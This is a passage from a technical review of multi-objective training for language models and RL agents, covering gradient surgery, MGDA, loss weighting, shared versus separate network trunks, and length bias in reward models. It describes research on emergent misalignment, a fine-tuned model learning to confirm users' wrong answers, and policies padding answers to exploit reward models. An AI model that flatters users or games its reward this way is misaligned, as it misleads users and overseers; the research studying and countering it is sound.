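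Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a method called PCGrad that removes the conflicting part of each gradient. If the inner product is zero or positive, it leaves both gradients alone. If it is negative, the method projects each gradient so that it is perpendicular to the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂/|g₂|²)g₂ = (1, 0) + 0.3·(−1.2, 1.6) = (0.64, 0.48)

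g₂′ = g₂ − (g₁·g₂/|g₁|²)g₁ = (−1.2, 1.6) + 1.2·(1, 0) = (0, 1.6)

The new total is (0.64, 2.08). Its inner products with g₁ and g₂ are 0.64 and 2.56, so both losses fall.

The same total is 2.2·g₁ + 1.3·g₂, so the optimiser moves in the same direction as it would under a penalty with c = 1.3/2.2 ≈ 0.59. At this point in training, any c between 0.30 and 0.83 would have improved both objectives. Surgery finds a suitable coefficient automatically and recomputes it at every step. If the gradients stop conflicting, both weights return to 1.

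Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, prove that PCGrad always amounts to rescaling the losses at each step. With more than two tasks, the loss weights are partly random because the method projects each gradient against the others in random order. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) points out that with three or more objectives, a single round of projections can still produce a step that worsens one of them.

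Surgery protects helpfulness, but for small steps of equal length, the plain sum in the example lowers the total loss about 10 per cent faster. Yu and colleagues accept that conflict isn't harmful by itself. They expect it to cause problems when the gradients also have very different lengths and curvature is high, meaning that the gradient changes quickly along the step. Estimates based on the current gradients are then too high for the gain on the dominant objective and too low for the damage to the other.

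"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" gives conditions under which one PCGrad step reaches a lower total loss than one step along the summed gradient. One condition is that the cosine of the angle between the gradients g₁ and g₂ is at most −2|g₁||g₂|/(|g₁|² + |g₂|²). In the example, the cosine is −0.6 and the limit is −0.8, so the condition isn't met and the theorem doesn't guarantee a lower total.

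Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, use the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which chooses weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. For two tasks it minimises |α·g₁ + (1 − α)·g₂|², which gives

α = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / |g₁ − g₂|²

limited to the range from 0 to 1. In the example α = 5.2/7.4 = 0.70, and the combined gradient is (0.35, 0.48). Its inner product with both gradients is 0.35, so the two losses fall at the same rate. This is again a weighted sum, with an effective c of 0.42. *MAdam* (2026) describes both methods this way, as weighted sums whose weights the software treats as constants when it differentiates.

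Sener and Koltun apply the method only to the trunk and train each head by ordinary gradient descent on its own loss. The heads also let them reduce the computation needed for the combination rule. They choose the weights from the gradients at z, which takes one backward pass for all the tasks together, instead of computing a separate gradient for all the trunk's parameters for each task. A plain sum with the same heads takes no more computation, however.

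Changing the weights at every step can change where training stops. If g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−3, 0), any gain for one objective is a loss for the other. PCGrad's weights of 4 and 4/3 cancel the gradients, as do MGDA's weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so both methods stop. The plain sum would continue, making the assistant less helpful for a larger fall in harm. In the earlier cosine problem, the gradients are opposed at every x, so both methods would stay wherever they started. That could be a trade-off that no fixed weighted sum reaches, but neither method can be set to meet a chosen limit on harm.

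### Loss scale and Adam

The size of a loss depends partly on its units. Measuring depth in centimetres instead of metres multiplies an absolute error by 100 without making the task more important. In a plain sum, this has the same effect as multiplying the task's weight by 100. The other methods respond differently. The table gives the effective coefficient when a developer multiplies the harm loss in the example by 10, hoping to make the assistant more careful. This coefficient is the weight on the original harm gradient divided by the weight on the helpfulness gradient.

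| Method | Original harm loss | Harm loss multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 10 |
| PCGrad | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| MGDA | 0.42 | 0.32 |

Under MGDA the change backfires, because the method gives less weight to longer gradients. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026), which adapts the method to language models, notes this bias towards objectives with small gradients. A common remedy is to scale every gradient to the same length, but then an objective that has almost finished training counts as much as one that has barely begun. *MGDA-Decoupled* instead computes the weights from gradients scaled by their losses, then applies those weights to the original gradients.

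Adding the logarithms of the losses also removes the effect of units, and it takes less compute because it needs only one backward pass. *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) mentions this method as a baseline. The gradient of log L is the gradient of L divided by L, so multiplying a loss by 10 does not change the gradient of its logarithm. But the method changes the objective, because minimising the sum of the logarithms is the same as minimising the product of the losses.

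The optimiser also complicates the comparison. Adam, a standard choice for language models, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradient. Multiplying the whole loss by 10 therefore has almost no effect on Adam's steps, whereas it would make plain gradient descent's steps ten times as long. The harm head's gradient comes only from the harm loss, so Adam largely cancels a fixed coefficient c in the head's updates. As a result, c hardly changes how quickly the harm head learns, though it still affects the trunk.

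Adam can also change which objectives improve. Its first step moves every parameter by the same amount, using only the sign of each gradient component. The plain sum (−0.2, 1.6) becomes (−1, 1), so helpfulness falls five times as much for the same reduction in harm. PCGrad's (0.64, 2.08) and MGDA's (0.35, 0.48) both become (1, 1), so the two methods take identical first steps. If g₂ were instead (−3, 1), PCGrad would give (0.1, 1.3), which improves both objectives, but Adam's first step would again follow (1, 1) and increase the harm loss.

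Under plain gradient descent, the length of the combined gradient also matters. In the original example it is 1.61 for the plain sum, 2.18 for PCGrad and 0.59 for MGDA. At a shared learning rate, PCGrad takes steps 35 per cent longer than the plain sum does, and could do better only because the learning rate was too low. A fair test requires tuning the learning rate for each method.

### Tests against a well-tuned sum

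Yu and colleagues reported that PCGrad improved results by more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning. Sener and Koltun reported that their method clearly beat all its baselines on three image datasets. In 2022 two groups repeated such comparisons with more carefully trained baselines and found no consistent advantage for methods of this kind.

Kurin and colleagues compared a plain sum, with every weight equal to 1, against PCGrad, MGDA and several related methods. They used three image datasets:

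- Multi-MNIST, where a network identifies two overlapping handwritten digits
- CelebA, where it predicts 40 attributes of a face
- Cityscapes, where it labels the parts of a street scene and estimates their depth

All the networks had a shared trunk and separate heads. On CelebA, the experimenters tuned the strength of a penalty on large weights for each method and added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They used validation data to choose when to stop training and reported results on separate test data. No method clearly beat the plain sum of the task losses on any of the three datasets. PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through CelebA, because it computed a full gradient for each of the 40 tasks.

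They also tested Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks, using a network with no separate heads. They stabilised training with the plain sum by normalising rewards, storing more past experience and penalising large weights in the policy. The plain sum then matched PCGrad on 10 tasks, contrary to earlier reports. PCGrad's average was slightly higher on 50 tasks, but the difference wasn't significant. A run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

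Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special methods mainly reduce overfitting, which ordinary regularisation also does. Without regularisation on CelebA, training on the plain sum could match them if stopped earlier. They also examined GradDrop, which randomly removes parts of gradients whose signs disagree. Removing parts at random without checking the signs gave very similar results, so resolving conflicts was probably not why GradDrop worked.

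In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) also tuned the weights of the sum. They trained models to translate English into French and one other language (Chinese, German or Romanian). For each pair, they trained 54 models, combining six learning rates with nine mixtures of the two languages, from 10 to 90 per cent French. They could tune the weights by changing the mixture because sampling a language more often has the same average effect as giving its loss a larger weight. They tuned the learning rate for the special methods too, and trained every model with Adam.

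For French with Chinese and French with German, the special methods only reached trade-offs that some fixed mixture also reached. Their weights barely moved during most runs, so they behaved much like fixed sums. For French with Romanian, which had far less data, weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results on both languages. The special methods kept their weights nearly equal and did significantly worse.

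Xin and colleagues also tested another use for the extra computation. MGDA cut training speed from 11.5 to 4.8 steps per second. A model with four times as many layers, trained on a plain weighted sum of the losses, ran at 5.5 steps per second and improved performance on both languages.

On CelebA, where they used plain gradient descent with momentum, the ranking of methods depended heavily on the learning rate. Published results for the same method also differed by more than the methods differed from one another:

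| Method | Average test error, Xin and colleagues | Range in earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 9.23% | 8.71–9.99% |
| PCGrad | 9.35% | 8.69–10.01% |
| MGDA | 9.53% | 8.25–10.82% |

The two groups disagree about whether the weights need tuning. On Cityscapes, where the labelling loss is about ten times the depth loss, Kurin and colleagues found equal weights good enough. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best trade-offs gave labelling a weight below 0.2. One possible reason is that Kurin and colleagues could choose a different stopping point for each measure, so no single model had to do well on all of them. A developer who has to deploy one model should rely more on the finding by Xin and colleagues, though a full search over weights and learning rates requires many training runs.

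### When tasks outnumber hidden units

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) shows that tuning the weights isn't always enough in linear networks with one shared hidden layer and a head for each task. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its own lowest loss at the same time, with any positive weights. With fewer units, the tasks compete for capacity, and minimizing a weighted sum can miss some of the balanced trade-offs, whatever the weights.

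Hu and colleagues tested this on data from a robot arm, using a network with a single hidden unit to predict three torques. They trained 100,000 models, each with random fixed weights on the three losses. Most of the solutions did well on only one or two tasks, leaving a large gap in the middle of the Pareto front. MGDA and a variant that needs less computation each found a solution in that gap, which is a real advantage over any fixed sum. But each method found only one solution, and Hu and colleagues don't claim that either works in general.

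The result is less relevant to an assistant with two objectives. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a network with one hidden unit, a weighted sum reaches the whole front if you can flip the signs of the tasks' ideal predictions so that no two are negatively correlated. With two tasks, you can always do this by flipping one if necessary. With three, you can't if each is negatively correlated with the other two, because flipping any one leaves the remaining two negatively correlated.

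When each task has its own output, adding hidden units can remove a conflict over capacity. A wide enough network with two heads, for example, can predict both helpfulness and harm perfectly. More units can't resolve a conflict over a shared output, since a single reply to a dangerous request can't both give full instructions and refuse.

### Results since 2025

Hu and colleagues left the question open for non-linear networks, and Xin and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, which is central to training assistants. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) notes that the usual assumptions behind the theory of weighted sums, such as convexity, don't carry over cleanly to language models. The theory therefore gives limited guidance here.

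Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, tested whether reducing conflict helps at all. They trained small transformers, the type of network used for language models, to draw coloured grids from descriptions and to answer questions about them, with both tasks sharing every parameter. They did 63 runs, covering seven methods of combining gradients, three data mixtures and three random seeds. One of the methods, CAGrad, uses the direction that most helps the objective that would improve least, while staying close to the average gradient.

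| Method | Answering questions | Drawing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.630 | 0.998 | 0.814 |
| PCGrad | 0.641 | 0.999 | 0.820 |
| CAGrad | 0.636 | 0.999 | 0.818 |
| MGDA | 0.389 | 1.000 | 0.694 |

The gains from PCGrad and CAGrad were much smaller than the variation between seeds, which was 0.037 for the plain sum. MGDA failed as the scaling example suggests. Drawing had a much smaller gradient than the questions, so MGDA favoured drawing at the expense of the questions. Conflict early in training also predicted the final average poorly, with a rank correlation of −0.198 and a 95 per cent interval that included zero.

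Jiang and colleagues then removed the conflict by projecting the drawing gradient at every step, which changed the average score by only −0.002. But there was little conflict to remove, since the two gradients were almost perpendicular and the conflict measure started at only 0.005. The experiment is good evidence that slight conflict does no harm, but it provides little evidence about strongly opposed objectives. The models were also tiny, with 3.2 to 6.7 million parameters.

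Results on full language models are mixed. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) tested models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters and found that a version of MGDA could be unstable and sometimes did worse than a weighted sum of rewards. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) applied CAGrad to preference losses for summarisation and safety in Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. It reports better trade-offs than existing methods that train without a reward model.

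Surgery can also treat the objectives unequally. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) considers a developer who adapts a model to a user's task without wanting it to become less safe. When the gradients conflict, the method projects only the user's gradient and then adds the safety gradient multiplied by a coefficient ρ. If g₁ is the user's gradient and g₂ the safety gradient, the result is

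(g₁ + 0.3·g₂) + ρ·g₂ = g₁ + (0.3 + ρ)·g₂

The projection acts as a safety penalty whose coefficient rises when the tasks conflict. The effective coefficient is 0.5 at ρ = 0.2, where both objectives improve, and 1.3 at ρ = 1, where performance on the user's task gets worse. The projection keeps the user's task from undoing safety training when steps are small, but it doesn't ensure progress on that task.

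The most favourable evidence comes from *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics, general chat and instruction following. The method applies PCGrad separately within each module. This raised average scores over ordinary mixed training by 4.3 points on Llama and 4.5 on Qwen, and it worked better than applying PCGrad to the whole gradient at once.

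Adjusting the gradients separately in each module departs further from a penalty. If two tasks conflict in one module but not in another, their gradients might be weighted 2.2 and 1.3 in the first and 1 and 1 in the second. A penalty with a single coefficient applies the same ratio in every module, so in general no such penalty gives the same step. This method does not require extra heads in the network.

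Cai and colleagues tested whether changing the data mixture would be enough by training Qwen on mathematics and chat in ratios of 1:9, 1:1 and 9:1. Even with 90 per cent mathematics, the model did worse than one trained on mathematics alone. However, they tried only three ratios, while Xin and colleagues tried nine, and they took most of their other settings from earlier work. A better-tuned mixture might close some of the gap.

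Estimates of the overhead of gradient surgery also differ. *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026), which proposes selecting compatible data instead, says that surgery often doubles or triples computation and memory use and is impractical for large models. Cai and colleagues report negligible overhead with software that spreads training across many processors. If the higher estimate is right, a developer could use the same computing budget for two or three complete runs with different fixed weights on the objectives.

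## How sharing and separation affect generalisation

Most tests of gradient methods use inputs that resemble the training data. An assistant's response to unfamiliar requests depends partly on what each objective has trained the trunk to represent.

### What a second objective teaches the trunk

Training a network on a second task can improve its results on the first, an idea that Rich Caruana developed in 1997. *Combination of Domain Knowledge and Deep Learning for Sentiment Analysis* (2019) gives the usual explanation. The extra task regularises the network by biasing it towards hypotheses that explain both tasks, and data from one task can improve results on another that has less data.

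If most of the dangerous requests in an assistant's training data mention bombs, the assistant could learn to refuse them just by recognising the word. That is no longer enough if the trunk also serves a harm head that has to judge replies about poison, fraud and stalking. The trunk then has to represent something closer to an intention to hurt people, which could help the assistant refuse new kinds of dangerous request. Part of this benefit would come from the extra examples, though, which a penalty could also use.

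Sharing can also hurt performance, which researchers call negative transfer. The second task may use up capacity that the first one needs. It may also teach the trunk features that are misleading for the first task. For instance, if the harmful replies in the training data happen to be long, the trunk may learn to represent length strongly, and a helpfulness head could start to rely on length.

A penalty narrows the set of acceptable solutions without requiring the network to represent the thing it penalises. An assistant that refuses every request mentioning chemicals may satisfy a harm penalty on all its training data without any general notion of harm. But a penalty on the assistant's own replies also sends a gradient back through the trunk, so the difference from a harm head is one of degree. Suppose the assistant complies with a request with probability p = σ(u·z), where z is the trunk's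 output and u is a list of output weights. If complying causes harm h, the penalty is c·h·p, and its gradient with respect to z is

c·h·p(1 − p)·u

Now suppose a harm head estimates the probability q = σ(w·z) that the request is dangerous. With the usual logarithmic loss, its gradient with respect to z is

(q − y)·w

where y is 1 for a dangerous request and 0 for a safe one. The penalty's gradient is zero for safe requests, where h = 0, and it shrinks as the assistant learns to refuse the dangerous ones. At p = 0.5 the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25, but at p = 0.01 it is only about 0.01. Once the assistant refuses the dangerous training requests, for whatever reason, the penalty has little more to teach the trunk. The head keeps training the trunk on both kinds of request until its estimates are right.

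The trunk learns more from a penalty when the training data contains pairs of similar requests that need opposite responses. For example, to explain how to kill a frozen computer process but refuse to explain how to kill a neighbour, the assistant has to tell the two requests apart, and the helpfulness loss and the penalty together train the trunk to do so.

### Which tasks help each other

Standley, Zamir and colleagues measured helpful and harmful sharing in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2019) by training a network on every combination of five vision tasks. The tasks were labelling objects, estimating depth, predicting the direction each surface faces (its normal), detecting keypoints, and detecting edges. The images came from scans of about 600 buildings, and the buildings used for testing were not in the training set. Each network had a shared trunk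 and a separate head for each task, and was trained on the plain average of the losses.

The table gives the change in performance when the smaller of two networks, with about 4 million parameters, learned several tasks at once.

| Tasks sharing a network | Compared with full-size networks for each task | Compared with smaller networks for each task, at equal total computation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −7.56% | −1.15% |
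| 3 | −7.23% | +4.23% |
| 4 | −10.69% | +4.86% |
| 5 | −19.00% | +0.34% |

Five separate networks clearly beat one shared network, but they used five times as much computation. When each separate network had a fifth of the shared network's computation, the advantage disappeared.

Results for individual pairs of tasks varied widely around these averages. In the smaller network, edge detection did 34.64 per cent worse when it shared a trunk with object labelling than when it had its own half-size network. In a larger network with 16.5 million parameters, the same pairing made edge detection 27.80 per cent better. Across all pairs, the results for the two network sizes had a correlation of only 0.08.

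More capacity doesn't guarantee that sharing will help. When Standley and colleagues trained the larger network on only 5 per cent of the data, adding object labelling again made edge detection worse, by 21.93 per cent. This goes against the common assumption that sharing helps most when data is scarce.

Predicting surface normals helped other tasks most consistently. It improved the other task in 15 of the 16 two-task networks that included it, though its own results tended to suffer. Standley and colleagues suggest that normals help because they are uniform across a flat surface and preserve the edges between surfaces. Similarity between tasks was a poor guide to whether they would train well together. Depth and normals both describe three-dimensional shape, but in the smaller network they did slightly worse together than apart.

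The best design often mixed sharing and separation. In the smaller network's setting, a well-chosen grouping of tasks beat five separate networks with half the computation. Even with enough computation for five full-size networks, the best design trained three of them on three tasks each and used one prediction from each, with the other two heads included only to improve the shared trunk.

Standley and colleagues did not tune their training settings and weighted every loss equally. Xin and colleagues found that tuning the weights can matter a good deal, so some of the apparent negative transfer may come from poor weighting.

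### Separating the policy from the value function

Many reinforcement learning agents have a policy head and a value head that share a trunk. The value loss shapes the trunk just as a second objective would, although the value estimate isn't an aim in its own right. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Phasic Policy Gradient* using Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically. Their baseline was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, with a shared trunk and a carefully tuned weight on the value loss.

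Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that PPO performed much worse when the policy and the value function had entirely separate networks, and in many games it showed no sign of progress. They explain that policy gradients are sparse and noisy, so the policy's trunk depends on the value loss to learn useful visual features.

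Cobbe and colleagues therefore proposed a compromise called Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG). It uses two networks, but the policy network also has a spare value head. For 32 rounds the policy trains without any value gradient. Then an auxiliary phase trains the spare head, and the trunk beneath it, on

L_value + β·KL(old policy, new policy)

The second term is a KL-divergence penalty that keeps the policy from changing while the trunk learns from the value loss.

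PPG learned faster than PPO in nearly every game. It had about twice as many parameters, but a single-network version did almost as well. That version blocked the value gradient from the trunk while the policy trained and let it through in the auxiliary phase. Most of the benefit therefore came from controlling when the value gradient reached the trunk rather than from the second network.

PPG's designers measured how fast it learned, not how well it played levels it had never seen. Raileanu and Fergus tested performance on unseen levels, and argue that a shared trunk can cause overfitting. In their example, two levels of the game Ninja begin with the same layout but different backgrounds, and the agent should move right in both. One level takes 24 steps to finish and the other 50, and the only reward is 10 points at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the opening position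 is worth 7.9 in the short level and 6.1 in the long one. To predict these values, the trunk has to recognise the background, which is irrelevant to how the policy should play a new level.

Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (DAAC) uses a separate network for the value function. Its policy network has a second head that predicts the advantage, which should depend less than the value does on how many steps remain. A variant, IDAAC, also trains the policy's trunk to remove information about which of two moments in a game came first. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels drawn from the full range. The table gives average scores over ten runs as a percentage of PPO's. The standard deviations are about 6.

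| Method | Training levels | Full range of levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did better on the training levels and DAAC did better on the full range of levels, as the overfitting explanation predicts. Raileanu and Fergus also tested variants of DAAC in four games, changing one part at a time. A single shared network with an added advantage head did not generalise as well as DAAC. Using two networks was not enough to match DAAC when the policy's second head predicted the value instead of the advantage, which meant the policy's trunk still learned from the value loss.

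*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared shared and separate trunks under three algorithms, including PPO and PPG, and measured how much each trunk's output revealed about which training level the agent was playing. With PPO, the separate policy trunk carried 20 per cent less of this information than a shared trunk, and the separate value trunk carried 35 per cent more.

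They also prove a limit on the generalisation gap, meaning the difference between average returns on the training levels and on all levels. The gap is at most

√(2D²·I/n)

where I is the information in the policy's trunk about the level, n is the number of training levels, and no return is larger than D/2 in size. With 200 levels and returns of at most 10, the limit is 2√I. Cutting I by 20 per cent lowers it by about 11 per cent, so the theorem supports the explanation but guarantees only a modest improvement.

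A separate design normally has more parameters, so Garcin and colleagues also varied network size. PPO with separate trunks still outperformed a shared version with four times as many parameters, which is good evidence that capacity alone doesn't explain the improvement. The result conflicts with the earlier finding that fully separate networks made PPO much worse on the same games, but different training settings may explain the conflict.

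PPG deliberately trains its policy trunk to predict values and still generalises well. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that PPG's auxiliary phase uses many times more data than each policy update. Garcin and colleagues found that training the policy's trunk to predict values improved performance only when the batches were large and varied. They suggest that varied data makes the trunk learn patterns in value that hold across levels rather than the quirks of each level.

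Separate parameters don't completely isolate the two objectives. In PPO with separate trunks, the policy's trunk carried 37 per cent more information about values than a shared trunk, even though no value gradient reached it. The value estimates still determine the advantages that train the policy, which changes where the agent goes and what it sees. A separate harm network would similarly influence an assistant if the network's scores were used to train it.

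### Modules that see different inputs

*Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* (Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki, 2024) varied how strictly a network divides its work while holding the number of parameters roughly constant. The agent earned a reward for stopping within 65 cm of a target that disappeared after 0.3 seconds. It had no landmarks, so it had to estimate its position from its own commands and noisy observations of its speed.

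The least specialised agent used one recurrent network (a network with memory) as its policy and another as its critic. In the most specialised agent, the policy and critic each had two modules. A recurrent module estimated the position and passed the result to a module without memory, which chose an action in the policy and calculated an action's value in the critic. In the critic, only the second module received the proposed action, so the first could not calculate the action's value.

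After training, the experimenters either multiplied the effect of the controls by 1.5 or 2, or pushed the agent off course. Across eight random seeds, the specialised agent adapted best to the new controls. In both kinds of test, agents with the specialised critic made smaller errors than those with the single-network critic. Ten times as much training narrowed the difference between the most and least specialised agents but did not remove it.

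Zhang and colleagues built another critic from the same two kinds of module as the specialised critic, but gave both modules the proposed action as input. This version did worse than the specialised critic and no better than the single network, so dividing the critic helped only when the division also restricted what each module could compute.

The specialised agent didn't always do better. During training, it could judge its speed more reliably from what it saw than from predictions based on its own commands, and it learned to rely on what it saw. When the experimenters made the visual information much noisier, the less specialised agent did better because it relied more on its predictions.

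Two features of the study call for caution in applying this result to penalties. First, according to the code and data notes for *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, the researchers chose each agent's saved version by its reward rate on the task they were about to analyse, so the scores on new tasks partly reflect selection on those tasks. Second, the agent had only one reward, so its modules separated steps in a calculation rather than competing objectives.

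### Limiting what spreads from fine-tuning

Language models provide a more direct test of penalties. Fine-tuning a model, or training it further on a smaller dataset, can change its behaviour on subjects far outside that dataset. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested ways of using a small set of examples of good behaviour to teach a model the narrow task without these wider effects.

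The experiments used two models. Qwen3-8B was trained on harmful medical advice, with the aim that it would give bad advice only on medical questions. Its alignment data was about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies. Gemma-2b-it was trained on problems about greatest common divisors. In some of them, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the model to confirm it. The model got better at these problems and at a related operation that wasn't in the data. It also became more likely to confirm wrong answers, both in mathematics and on questions about capital cities and medicine. Its alignment data was replies that corrected users' mistakes about capital cities.

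| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Adds the alignment examples to the training data | Did not prevent the spread |
| Up-weighting | Gives those examples a larger weight in the loss | Reduced the spread but harmed the task |
| KL penalty | Penalises changes to the original model's word probabilities on the alignment data | Among the best trade-offs for medical advice, promising for agreement with errors |
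| Preference training | Trains on pairs of aligned and misaligned replies | Among the best trade-offs for medical advice |
| Representation constraint | Penalises changes to the model's internal activations on the alignment data | Promising for agreement with errors |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of the task gradient that lies along the alignment gradient | Best trade-off for agreement with errors, but with wide error margins |
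| Safe LoRA | Projects parameter changes onto a subspace associated with safety training | Poor in both settings |
| O-LoRA | Gives each dataset its own small set of added parameters | Poor |

O-LoRA comes closest to architectural separation, and an ordinary penalty beat it. However, O-LoRA is only one way of separating parameters, and it was designed for learning a series of tasks without forgetting earlier ones.

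Mixing and the KL penalty can use the same examples but affect the model differently. Suppose the original model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the alignment example contains the first. Mixing pushes the 0.6 towards 1, which encourages the model to memorise the example. The KL penalty has no effect until fine-tuning changes the probabilities, and then pushes both back towards their original values. A commenter on the post pointed out that the KL penalty therefore resembles mixing in more replies from the original model, so the difference could depend partly on where the alignment examples came from.

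The choice of alignment data also mattered. For medical advice, mixing worked better with a more varied safety dataset. The mathematics model stopped confirming wrong answers to greatest common divisor problems only when the alignment examples were about greatest common divisors. Azarbal and colleagues reproduced this limit in a toy task where Gemma learned to assign colours to points based on an accompanying word. After they reversed the colours for words about positive emotions, accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding one word from another category usually restored accuracy on that word and little else, while adding five often helped other categories too.

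*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) also found that a KL penalty reduced emergent misalignment, but the penalty made learning much harder when the task required a large change from the original model. The paper concludes that mixing in carefully selected safety data is currently the best defence. *Selective Generalization* found that mixing worked poorly, but it used a small and less varied set of examples, so the two results need not conflict. For a developer, choosing better alignment data may matter more than choosing between mixing and a penalty.

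### How to isolate the architecture

None of these experiments compares a penalty with a separate head while holding everything else constant. Such a test could train several versions of an assistant on the same requests, replies and harm labels. Every version would have the same penalty on harmful replies, and they would differ only in these ways:

- **Penalty only.** The assistant has no harm head, and its trunk is slightly larger to keep the number of parameters equal.
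- **Harm head.** The head's loss also trains the trunk.
- **Blocked harm head.** A stop-gradient keeps the head's loss from reaching the trunk.
- **Shuffled harm head.** The head trains the trunk on randomly reassigned harm labels.
- **Separate trunks.** The assistant and the harm head each have a smaller trunk of their own.

If the ordinary harm head improved behaviour on new requests but the blocked one didn't, the improvement would have come from the harm loss's effect on the trunk. The shuffled head would show whether any extra loss has the same effect by discouraging overfitting. Each version would also need the same amount of tuning.

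Once the versions performed equally well on familiar requests, the researcher would test both objectives on unfamiliar ones. Disguised dangerous requests would test harm avoidance, while new kinds of task and harmless questions that sound dangerous would test helpfulness. Testing only for harm would favour an assistant that refused more often. The researcher should choose which saved version to test before looking at any of these results. They should also repeat the comparison with networks of different sizes, since training on the same two tasks together can hurt performance in a small network and improve it in a larger one.

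## Reward models with a head for each quality

Answer length is easier to study than harm because software can count tokens exactly, and researchers have tried both a penalty on length and a separate head for it. Length also matters in practice because reward models tend to give long answers higher scores, and a policy trained on those scores learns to pad its answers.

### Why reward models favour long answers

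Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, ranked by people. Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated preferences. Training increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

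The study measured how much of the gain in reward came from length by sorting the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing scores before and after training within each band. Improvement within bands accounted for 2 per cent of the total gain on WebGPT, 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack. The rest came from a shift towards longer answers.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's in 56 per cent of comparisons, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary PPO. On the other two datasets, the length formula did slightly better than the learned reward. The judges may be biased towards long answers, but that can't fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer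 text on WebGPT and RLCD, yet those answers won only 48 and 52 per cent of comparisons respectively.

The preference data only mildly favoured longer answers, which won in 56 per cent of WebGPT pairs, 60 per cent of Stack pairs and 63 per cent of RLCD pairs. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the reward models' scores was between 0.55 and 0.72. Singhal and colleagues traced this to a small set of easy examples. The models' predictions had low confidence on most pairs throughout training. Confidence became high mainly on pairs where the longer answer had won, and nearly all the high-confidence mistakes were on pairs where the shorter answer had won.

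### Penalties and other remedies

The length penalty that Singhal and colleagues tested changes the reward during reinforcement learning to

R′ = R + (1 − length/N)·σ

where N is a maximum length and σ is a running estimate of how much rewards vary. Each extra token therefore costs σ/N. On WebGPT and Stack, training with this penalty failed to increase the reward at all. On RLCD it cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the judges preferred ordinary PPO's answers 56 per cent of the time.

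Changing the reward model's training data worked better in some cases. Balancing removes pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often at each difference in length. Random pairing adds examples in which an answer to the question beats an answer to a different question. The table lists each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, followed by its correlation with length.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
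|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Random pairing added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

No remedy worked on all three datasets. Balancing left the WebGPT model barely better than chance and hardly changed the correlation on RLCD. On Stack it lowered accuracy by eight points, but the resulting policy wrote answers of 148 tokens, which the judges preferred to ordinary PPO's 57 per cent of the time.

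### ODIN's two heads

*ODIN* (2024) moves the correction into the reward model's architecture. The final layer outputs two numbers instead of one, a quality score r_Q = W_Q·z and a length score r_L = W_L·z, where z is the trunk's output and each W is a list of weights. Training minimises three kinds of loss together:

- **Ranking loss.** This is the usual loss for preference pairs, applied to the total score r_Q + r_L.
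- **Length loss.** For a batch of answers with lengths L, this is |ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L), where ρ is the ordinary linear correlation. It falls as the quality score loses its correlation with length and the length score gains one. Its minimum is −1.
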